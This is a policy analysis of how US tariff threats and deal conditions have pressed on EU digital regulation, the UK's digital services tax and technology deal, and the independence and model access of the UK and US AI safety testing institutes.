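Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland, in late July 2025. The written terms followed on 21 August in the Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The EU said it intended to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. The United States committed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, including the ordinary tariff, except where the ordinary tariff was already higher. Duties on steel, aluminium and copper stayed at 50 percent, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025). The EU also suspended the counter-tariffs it had adopted on 24 July, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU, US publish Joint Statement on transatlantic trade and investment*.

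In the joint statement, both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirms that it will not introduce network usage fees, which would make large content companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic, and both sides rule out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not name the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act, so American negotiators can argue that all three contain unjustified barriers, and the Commission can deny it.

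Elsewhere, the document is much more specific. It names the EU's deforestation regulation, its carbon border levy and two laws on corporate sustainability, and for one of these the EU commits to propose changes to the rules on civil liability. The negotiators could therefore write a specific promise about a European law when they had agreed on one. The United States also promised to lower its car tariffs from the first day of the month in which the Commission formally proposed the EU's own tariff cuts, but the document doesn't tie any tariff to a digital law in this way.

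The framework is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025), and its vague digital clause settled little. On 25 August, four days after its publication, Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs on countries that keep digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets regulations, and to restrict exports of American chips to them.

### Lutnick's offer

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked metals tariffs to European digital law when he met EU trade ministers in Brussels on 24 November 2025. European governments wanted relief from the 50 percent tariffs. Lutnick said that if the EU found a more balanced approach to its digital rules, Washington would work with it to resolve the steel and aluminium issues.

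He presented this as an offer to reduce the steel tariff, which his own government had doubled from 25 to 50 percent that June. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called the proposal blackmail. Other commissioners answered more mildly that the rules applied to all companies regardless of origin and were not part of the trade talks.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU adopt, change or drop a particular act. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on foreign service companies or exclusion from public contracts, but the member states must first agree by a qualified majority that coercion has taken place. Lutnick's proposal came close to the legal definition of coercion, but the Commission did not invoke the instrument, probably in part because a trade war would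 have put the 15 percent ceiling at risk.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change course. Its list of possible targets included SAP, Spotify and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models. The threat did not depend on tariffs, and it put pressure on firms that might lobby Brussels for a compromise, as Japanese exporters lobbied Tokyo over rice in Davis's study.

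In October 2026, almost a year after the metals offer, the Commission told member states that Washington had renewed its warning that it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. This is according to two people who spoke to Politico, in a report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission declined to comment. If their account is right, the American demand had narrowed. Softer enforcement is also easier to deliver than a new law, because the Commission can slow a case or reduce a fine without asking Parliament.

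Some evidence suggests that trade has already affected enforcement. Reuters reported in early September 2025 that the Commission had held back a fine on Google over its advertising business after Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič objected. The Commission fined the company €2.95 billion a few days later.

### The Google fine and the 2026 investigation

The EU was slow to carry out its side of the framework. Reuters' *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026) reports that Trump threatened "much higher" levies unless the EU removed its duties on American industrial goods by 4 July 2026, and that the European Parliament voted on the cuts on 16 June. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that in June he also threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries planning digital services taxes.

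On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It objected to how Google ranks its search results and to Google's restrictions on steering customers to other offers (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). American officials immediately said the fine put the trade deal in jeopardy and created "massive uncertainty" for exporters (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

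Trump responded the next day with a long social media post. He said that it should serve as notice of an immediate investigation into the "robbing" of American companies, that the penalties "will be entirely reversed", and that he expected a substantial tariff on the EU "at the earliest possible moment" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A post is not enough to open an investigation under the statute. The Trade Representative has to do that, and the finding and public comments have to come before any duty. Only the Commission or the EU's courts can reverse the fine.

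Four months later, Washington proposed a tariff on EU goods with a different justification. On 25 November 2026, the USTR (2026) determined that the manufacturing policies of 14 economies, including the EU, were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. According to Stan's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (2026), the complaint concerns "structural excess capacity", meaning factory output that subsidies keep high. The proposed rate for EU goods is 15 percent, and comments are due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

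American officials do not intend the new rates to exceed those in the earlier deals, according to Money.pl's *Bruksela odpowiada Trumpowi ws. nowych ceł. Oczekuje jednego* (2026). The Commission insists on that ceiling, and Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, notes that the European Parliament secured safeguard clauses in case Washington breaks its commitments. If a new 15 percent duty were added to an ordinary tariff of 4 percent, the product would face 19 percent, which would break the 2025 promise. Šefčovič denies that the EU is a source of excess capacity, as Teraz.sk's *Šefčovič* (2026) reported. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, warned that European concessions were no blank cheque (Lange, in *Neue US-Zölle*). On 1 December, steel and aluminium duties still reached 50 percent, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?*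 (2026).

By then the metals tariffs had been at 50 percent for a year and a half, and Europe had kept the laws that Lutnick wanted it to rebalance. The pressure may still have made the fines smaller. The €890 million fine (about $1 billion) was far below the legal maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, which would be around $40 billion based on its 2025 revenue. But the Commission has rarely come near its maximum fines in any competition case, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the pressure reduced the fine.

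### Do the rules single out American firms?

Most of the companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers under its Digital Markets Act are American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The others are ByteDance, which is Chinese, and Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. Large European technology firms such as SAP and Spotify fall outside the law, and Spotify benefits from it as a competitor of Apple. Because the fines also go into the EU budget, the law can look to officials in Washington like a tax on successful foreign companies.

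The history of the Digital Markets Act gives the American complaint some support, because a threshold that uses neutral numbers can still be chosen with particular companies in mind. While the act was still a proposal in 2021, Andreas Schwab, who led Parliament's work on it, said that it should concentrate on the biggest American platforms. He saw no reason to add a European gatekeeper just to please President Biden.

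The EU replies that the thresholds measure size and that the largest platforms happen to be American. Smaller American companies also benefit from the law. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, has used it to open its own app store on iPhones in Europe. The American complaint is weaker still for the AI Act, because its computing threshold would also cover a French or Chinese model of the same size, and its rules for high-risk uses bind European banks, employers and makers of medical devices.

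European leaders also argue that the EU should not change its laws in exchange for relief from steel tariffs. Elected legislators passed these laws, and a company under investigation is entitled to a decision based on evidence rather than on trade talks. Yielding on one law could also invite more demands, and American demands already cover digital taxes, content rules and competition law.

The joint statement makes this principle harder to defend. The same document that fixed the EU's tariff rates included its promises to propose changes to a corporate sustainability law and to address American concerns about others. Brussels was already revising some of those laws for its own reasons, but it was willing to let Washington count the revisions as part of a deal. Its refusal to bargain over digital law looks more like a judgement about which laws matter most than a general rule.

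### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick made his offer, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. Under the proposal, the rules for high-risk systems would apply once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and their negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May 2026. Both sides then had to adopt it formally before 2 August, when the first of the original deadlines fell.

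| Obligation | Original date | Date in the May 2026 compromise |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
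| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The compromise also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. It gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models gained little, because the delay left their testing and reporting duties in place.

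The four tests for a trade concession give a much weaker result here than they did for Canada's tax. No published text ties the omnibus to the trade talks. The closest evidence is a November 2025 *Financial Times* report in which an unnamed EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This suggests that the EU heard American views, but it does not establish that a tariff depended on the adjustments.

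The timing is slightly more consistent with US pressure having played a role. In early July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but in November, after the Turnberry deal and Trump's August threat, the Commission proposed one. Lutnick's offer came too late to have caused the proposal, though it could have influenced the negotiations that followed.

The omnibus did not amend the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, the laws Washington mainly wanted changed. Within the AI Act, American officials had objected to the code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission published it anyway in July 2025. The delay benefits American companies that sell hiring software or medical AI, but it also benefits their European competitors.

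Domestic pressure explains most of what happened. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied with the law, but the European standards bodies failed to finish these standards on time in 2025. Without them, manufacturers would have had to meet the legal requirements with little guidance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in June 2025, weeks before Turnberry, that a postponement was possible if the standards were late. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had set much of the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

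A similar delay would probably have happened without any American threat. The threats may still have helped the people in Brussels who already wanted a delay, much as foreign demands helped Schmidt at Bonn. A commissioner who feared a tariff had one more reason to agree with Airbus. European civil society groups criticised the omnibus as a surrender to Washington and to large technology companies. That criticism would be stronger if the Commission had delayed the rules for the most powerful models.

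## Technology cooperation made conditional on trade: the US–UK deal

In its dispute with the EU, the United States threatened new tariffs and refused to lower existing ones. With the UK, it also took a milder step, holding back cooperation it had promised three months earlier in the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 (the "Tech Prosperity Deal" in most news reports). The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and a sentence near the end of its text makes it depend on an earlier agreement on trade.

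### The Economic Prosperity Deal

That earlier agreement is the Economic Prosperity Deal. The two governments published its general terms in May 2025. Its tariff terms are precise. British carmakers can send 100,000 vehicles a year to the United States at a 10 percent tariff and pay 25 percent on the rest, according to Tax Research UK. Britain removed a 20 percent tariff on American beef within an existing quota and opened a new duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes, TechInformed reported. British steel faces a 25 percent tariff instead of 50 percent, a Tata Steel director told members of Parliament in February 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026).

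The rest of the deal is vague. It promises talks on digital trade, cooperation between regulators and economic security. Duncan Edwards of BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business group, told the same hearing that this part "deals in big principles" and can be interpreted in different ways. American negotiators saw it as an opening for a major change in trade between the two countries. The British had red lines, but the published text did not include them. Nine months after the announcement, all of these subjects were still under discussion.

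In one of the vague promises, Britain agreed to discuss which technical standards count as "international". Britain mostly adopts standards from global bodies in which each country has one vote, and withdraws national standards that conflict with them. Many American standards come from private organisations. Scott Steedman of BSI, the British standards body, warned the committee that if those also counted as international, British regulators could lose control over which standards apply. He thought Washington was using tariffs to extract this concession. BSI runs the system he was defending, so it has a stake in the outcome.

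### What the two governments signed

The governments signed the technology deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* lists eight areas of work on AI. Science agencies in both countries intend to share computing time, work together on automated laboratories, and run joint research programmes, for instance on models for cancer medicine and fusion energy. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop models for missions to the Moon and Mars. Other items cover training workers, building secure infrastructure, and promoting exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The only item that directly concerns the testing of advanced models is a closer partnership between the UK institute and the US center.

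The item in the memorandum most relevant to regulation is a plan to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase it does not define. A British law requiring pre-release testing would not breach the memorandum, but an American negotiator could argue that the law went against its spirit.

Almost every promise in the deal is something the two sides "intend" to do. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a law firm's analysis from the week of the signing, found the document light on detail and noted that it commits neither government to change its laws or trade rules. The nuclear chapter has targets, such as reviewing reactor designs within two years and ending dependence on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028, but the AI chapter has no dates or amounts.

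Under its closing provisions, the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits nobody to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, it ends 180 days after the notice. Ministers intend to set up a working group within six months and review progress within a year, with both periods starting only when the memorandum becomes operative.

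### A reward that Washington can withhold

The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal. The governments did not define substantive progress, set a date for it or name anyone to judge it, so each can decide for itself whether the condition holds. A government that wants to stop the cooperation can declare that there has been too little progress instead of giving 180 days' notice, and the deadlines for the working group and the review then never start.

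Although Britain could do the same on paper, in practice the condition helps the side that wants the cooperation less. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* argues that Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive after Brexit, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many. The condition also applies in only one direction, since no tariff cut depends on progress on technology.

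If Britain refuses to make further trade concessions, it returns to its position before September 2025. By that measure, the memorandum is part of a package deal rather than a threat. But Starmer had already presented the memorandum to voters as a "generational step change" in relations with the US. Losing a benefit is embarrassing for a government that has already announced it, so withholding the benefit starts to work like a penalty.

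Suspending cooperation is a more credible form of pressure than threatening tariffs, because it does the United States little harm. Postponing a working group hurts almost nobody there, although American scientists and model testers lose some British help. But Britain also loses little, which limits the pressure on it. Steedman told the committee that the two countries were already cooperating on quantum standards and did not need the technology deal to do so. Edwards said that work on small nuclear reactors was moving forward despite the suspension. If the British government conceded, it would give up tax revenue or control over its own rules in return for a programme that had no budget and was partly going ahead anyway.

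### The suspension of December 2025

The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, kept the digital services tax in her Budget of 26 November 2025. The United States suspended the technology deal in the second week of December, and British officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote the next day that work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on the trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

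Kratsios did not say publicly which British rules were the problem, and the unnamed officials who did gave different lists. The Financial Times reported frustration over rules on food and industrial goods, while the New York Times mentioned food safety and digital regulation. In City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, a British official said Washington was pressing on food standards, industrial regulation and digital taxes in parallel talks, and called the suspension "hardball negotiating".

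The timing suggests that the Budget played a part, but it can't have been much of a surprise. Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said in June that Britain planned to keep the tax. American negotiators had months to object before signing the technology deal in September.

The British government avoided a quarrel. A spokesman for Starmer called it "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The government said it looked forward to resuming work and pointed to the two countries' 1 December agreement on medicines. The United States had promised to exempt British medicines from its national security tariffs, and Britain had made commitments about its medicines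 market. Richard Torbett, head of the British pharmaceutical industry's association, told the committee that his industry had wanted those commitments for years. As at the Bonn summit, progress was easiest where a strong domestic lobby already favoured what foreign governments were asking for.

Christy reported for Reuters on 25 February 2026, citing the Financial Times, that the US and UK had tentatively restarted work. They had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit. The report did not mention AI among the subjects of the new talks.

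### The dispute over the digital services tax

Since April 2020, the tax has taken 2 percent of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company pays only if it earns more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from users in Britain, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The tax raises about £800 million a year, which implies roughly £40 billion of taxed revenue. The official forecast for 2030/31 is £1.4 billion, according to *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025).

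The digital services tax is a tax on revenue, so a company owes it even in a year when it makes little profit. Washington mainly objects that most of the companies that pay it are American. The British government replies that large platforms earn money from British users but book much of the profit elsewhere. The three taxed categories don't include sales of AI models, but they do cover search engines that use AI. In a September 2026 letter, reproduced in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaign groups asked the government to extend the tax to AI companies.

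City AM reported that in spring 2025 British officials looked for ways to reduce the tax's burden on American companies without lowering the total it raised. Kirkwood writes that Starmer's government almost cut the tax in return for lower tariffs. TaxWatch's *Has the Chancellor agreed a $6 billion tax break* estimated that dropping it would cost £2.8–3.5 billion from 2026 to 2029.

In April 2026 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on Britain unless it dismantled its digital services tax (White (2026), in *Trump Makes Fresh US Tariff Threat Over UK Digital Tax*). On 26 June he threatened a 100 percent tariff, but it was not clear at first whether this covered Britain. Datoc (2026), in *Trump threatens '100% tariff' on Europe over digital services tax*, described it as aimed at European countries that bring in a new tax, while Ingham (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that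 tax US tech giants*, took it to include existing taxes. Business groups warned that a dispute could cost British manufacturers billions (Koopman (2026), in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*).

The threat also came about a day after the EU ratified its own trade deal with Washington (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). A British minister could reasonably wonder how much a completed deal would protect the UK.

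By August the administration was telling Britain that its tariff threat was "not a bluff", and Andy Burnham's new government said it was open to discussing the digital services tax, according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. But Politico reported that the government meant to replace the tax with "a global solution" once one was in place, not to scrap it outright. That is hardly a concession, because the Treasury had always described the tax as temporary.

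The best-known proposal for a global solution is Pillar One, a plan governments negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It would let countries tax a share of the profits of about 100 of the world's largest companies, wherever they are based. That share is 25 percent of any profit above a 10 percent margin, according to Law360's *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (2026). If a company made a profit of £30 billion on revenue of £100 billion, £20 billion would be above that margin, and the countries where its customers live could tax £5 billion between them. To take part, countries would have to give up digital services taxes like Britain's. Trump disowned the OECD tax deal on his first day back in office, so Britain's promise to repeal its tax when Pillar One arrives commits it to little for now.

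The other obstacle is the Online Safety Act, a 2023 British law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful content. The regulator Ofcom has enforced the act's rules on illegal content since March 2025. American officials object to the act partly on free speech grounds and partly because it could be used against encryption. Kirkwood thinks it may be even more contentious in Washington than the tax.

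In early September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also complained that Britain's alignment with EU rules was making it harder to expand the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026). Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats had assured American officials that he would not target American technology companies (PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026)). In late October, Kirkwood described the technology deal as only partly revived, with no agreement on online safety or the tax, which was still 2 percent.

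### The £31 billion of company pledges

The British government announced the memorandum together with £31 billion of investment by American companies, mostly in data centres. Microsoft promised £22 billion, Google £5 billion, and other companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, about £4 billion. The government also said that a planned "AI growth zone" in north-east England could attract up to £30 billion and create 5,000 jobs, according to Capacity's *US ices out the UK*.

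None of this money depends on the memorandum. When Washington suspended the deal, the BBC reported that the companies' plans were believed to be unaffected. Two months later Edwards told the committee that he had no reason to doubt the pledges were made in good faith and that some of the investments were going ahead. He added that commercial terms, planning permission, grid connections and energy prices could still delay them.

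By the following autumn some of the pledges had fallen through. Kirkwood points to OpenAI, which The Guardian reported in April 2026 had pulled out. The two governments had already restarted their talks by then, so the suspension does not obviously explain the withdrawal. If the announced figures add up, OpenAI's share was at most about an eighth of the total, and most of the £31 billion still depends on Microsoft. Local opposition to data centres has also grown.

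The pledges therefore give Washington less leverage than the size of the announcement suggests. The president can suspend a government programme overnight, but Microsoft decides where to build based on customers, land and electricity. The British government may still have worried that a public quarrel would deter investors.

### An agreed sequence, or leverage?

The United States may have done only what both governments had agreed, since Britain signed a text that made the technology deal conditional on progress on trade, and slow progress delayed it. Alternatively, Washington may have used a science and AI programme to get changes in unrelated rules. The Economic Prosperity Deal helps to decide between these readings, because the condition refers only to implementing that deal.

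| American complaint | Place in the Economic Prosperity Deal |
|---|---|
| Standards for industrial goods | Britain agreed to discuss what counts as an international standard |
| Food safety rules | Both sides affirm that imported food must meet the importing country's standards |
| Barriers to digital trade | Both sides promise to negotiate provisions |
| Digital services tax | Not included |
| Online Safety Act | Not included |

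The first reading fits the complaint about standards well, since Britain had promised to talk and, by Edwards's account, the talks were going slowly. It fits food safety badly, because Britain can put the deal fully into effect and still refuse meat that breaks its rules. It hardly fits the tax at all, because the May agreement left the tax out. Americans for Tax Reform's *US-UK Trade Deal Disappoints* complained that the agreement did nothing to eliminate it. If the tax was a reason for the suspension, Washington was using the condition to reopen a subject it had failed to get into the original deal.

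However, the evidence that the tax was a reason comes from unnamed officials, and Kratsios cited only the trade deal. The promise to negotiate on digital trade is also broad enough that an American official could claim it covers the tax. Leverage is still the better description of the dispute as a whole, because by the summer of 2026 the president was openly demanding an end to the tax, and a deal signed more than a year earlier had settled nothing about it.

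In *UK trade with the US*, its written evidence to the same committee, the technology trade association CCIA advised Britain to address American concerns if it wanted lasting agreements and no retaliation. Those concerns cover the tax, competition law, the Online Safety Act and surveillance powers, which are the responsibility of several departments and regulators. CCIA also proposed that Britain promise not to let its competition regime "unreasonably or unjustifiably restrict U.S. commerce", wording adapted from an American agreement with Cambodia. It presents this as a backstop that would leave the British regulator free to act in normal cases. But if the text didn't settle who decides what is unreasonable, Washington could invoke the promise as freely as it invoked "substantive progress".

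Campaigners expect each concession to lead to another demand, and Canada's experience partly supports this view. A year after Canada dropped its digital tax, Greer said the administration would give Canada no credit for its trade concessions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026). The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, had concluded in July 2025 that neither Canada's withdrawal of its tax nor Britain's earlier concessions on digital policy had brought much benefit. Greer's remark gave Burnham's government reason to doubt that conceding would spare Britain a tariff.

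Public opinion makes it somewhat easier for British ministers to refuse. Tax Justice UK's *Brits don’t want the government to cave to Trump on tax* reports a poll in which 64 percent of those with a view opposed using the tax as a bargaining chip. However, 45 percent were unsure, so that is only about 35 percent of everyone asked, and Tax Justice UK campaigns to keep the tax. Ministers could also draw on an argument Greer made at Harvard on 3 December 2026. He said that the State Department used to give away access to the American market for "lofty joint statements at a summit", which was "not a fair trade" (Furman (2026), in *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*). British ministers could raise the same objection to giving up £800 million a year for a non-binding memorandum.

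## What a deal can do to a safety institute

Ministers set up the UK institute and the US Commerce Department set up the US center, both without legislation. Both governments can therefore change these bodies much faster than they can repeal a tax, which makes an institute easy to include in a deal. A deal could affect an institute in five ways.

| Change | Clearest example | What it takes to reverse |
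|---|---|---|
| New name or remit | UK institute, February 2025 | A minister's decision, though lost staff and research take longer to replace |
| Legal powers withheld | The British AI bill | An Act of Parliament, which cannot reach models already released |
| Tie to a foreign counterpart | The clause joining the UK institute and the US center | Written notice from either government |
| Control of access to models | The White House request of September 2026 | A word from Washington, though nobody can rerun a missed pre-release test |
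| Closure or merger | Planned staff cuts at the US center, February 2025 | Years of rebuilding a team and the trust of developers |

### A new name or remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. A new team run jointly with the Home Office would study how criminals use AI for fraud and for making images of child abuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but this was hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement.

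The evidence that the new name was a gift to Washington is weak by the four tests for a trade concession. Kyle did not mention trade in his announcement, and the trade terms that the two governments published in May do not mention the institute. The timing fits only loosely, because the announcement came three days after Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and officials are unlikely to have arranged a joint team with the Home Office in that time. Vance had not asked Britain to rename anything, so there was no specific demand for the change to match, although dropping bias and free speech certainly suited the Trump administration.

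The government also had its own reasons for the renaming. It had spent January promoting AI as a source of growth, and voters probably find protection from hackers and fraudsters easier to understand than protection from models that do not exist yet. The renaming does not clearly pass any of the four tests.

Despite its new name, the institute still raises concerns about AI safety, its original subject. In November 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research wrote to the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

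The US center changed more. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had told outside scientists working with the center to drop terms such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their agreed tasks. When Lutnick renamed the center in June, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and he gave it the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules. The US did not make these changes as a concession to anyone. The center could now supply American trade negotiators with evidence that a foreign testing rule is unnecessary, but its new job also gave foreign governments a reason to doubt that evidence. The second renaming, in 2026, merely followed Trump's preference for the words "Super Intelligence".

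The center has since moved closer to the White House. ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. In August members of Congress began to ask why the center had stopped publishing its test reports. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

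The informal reporting line matters for trade because the White House also sets tariffs and promotes exports of American AI. When the same people receive the test results and promote the models, a foreign partner cannot tell whether silence about a model means the testers found nothing.

### The British AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a law would follow within a year. It would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

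Ten days after Kyle's Munich announcement, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill. The short bill would have required companies to give the institute large models to test. Ministers had first planned to publish it before Christmas 2024, but three Labour sources now did not expect it before the summer. One said that Trump's election had made the draft's future uncertain, because ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

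This is better evidence of American influence than anything about the renaming, because people who knew about the bill gave Trump as a reason. But they were anonymous, and they described a wish to stay close to Washington and attract investment, not a response to a tariff threat. The bill also faced obstacles at home. By June 2025 the government wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which British musicians and publishers were fighting the technology companies over.

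The four tests do not work well when a government shelves a bill because it expects an American objection. The United States then has no need to make a demand that could be compared with the outcome, and the government has no old policy to abandon under pressure. Influence of this kind could be common and leave almost no trace.

Burnham's government has gone back and forth on AI regulation. In September 2026 a spokesperson said it should not assume existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In early October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

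Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law. The government's reply, published on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on such principles in November 2027, when Britain will chair it. He accepts that governments may have to introduce some safeguards sooner, but there is still no timetable for a bill.

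On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further and rejected a law on independent testing. He argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, including technology it needs for defence, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted such checks to become an established requirement, as they are for aircraft and medicines, which is close to what the shelved bill would have done.

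Reynolds's argument has some merit. A British testing law would bind only companies that sell in Britain, and a developer that disliked it could launch there late or not at all. The institute might then see a new model later than it does under the voluntary system. However, American developers still sell in the EU, where the AI Act requires them to test their largest models and the Commission can fine them. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU is a much larger market and the Act leaves most of the testing to the developers themselves, whereas a British law would require them to hand over unreleased models.

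His argument works like coercive linkage without a threat, although he does not mention tariffs. A minister who believes that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it regulates will hesitate to do so, even if Washington never raises the subject.

### A partnership that depends on trade

One clause of the Technology Prosperity Deal commits the UK institute and the US center to work together on standards and methods for measuring AI models, research on what the most advanced models can do, and staff exchanges. The institutes had already agreed to much of this in a standalone agreement in April 2024. The technology deal takes effect only alongside progress on trade, so including the partnership in it gives either government a pretext for stopping the work during a dispute over beef or taxes.

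The December 2025 suspension probably did little damage to testing. Suspending the newer memorandum does not cancel the older one, and four months later Anthropic still gave the UK institute its Mythos model.

A closer tie could still affect what the UK institute does. It is the richer partner, but the US center has White House backing. If the two bodies design tests together, the British side may do much of the work while Washington influences which models British testers can access. The UK institute would also write standards with a partner whose instructions include opposing burdensome foreign regulation, so a proposal that made compulsory testing easier might make little progress.

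Common methods let each government make sense of the other's results, but they do not require a trade deal. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that evaluators in the United States and several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence. Hours later, Burnham told the same meeting that Britain wanted to help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

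The two men met in New York on 22 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

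The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government followed this policy with every new frontier model.

The security argument is reasonable up to a point. A model that is good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, so a government may want time to repair its own networks before more people can use the model. The argument is weaker for a model that is already on sale, because criminals can use it like any other customer while British testers still lack the versions without safeguards that would show what it can do.

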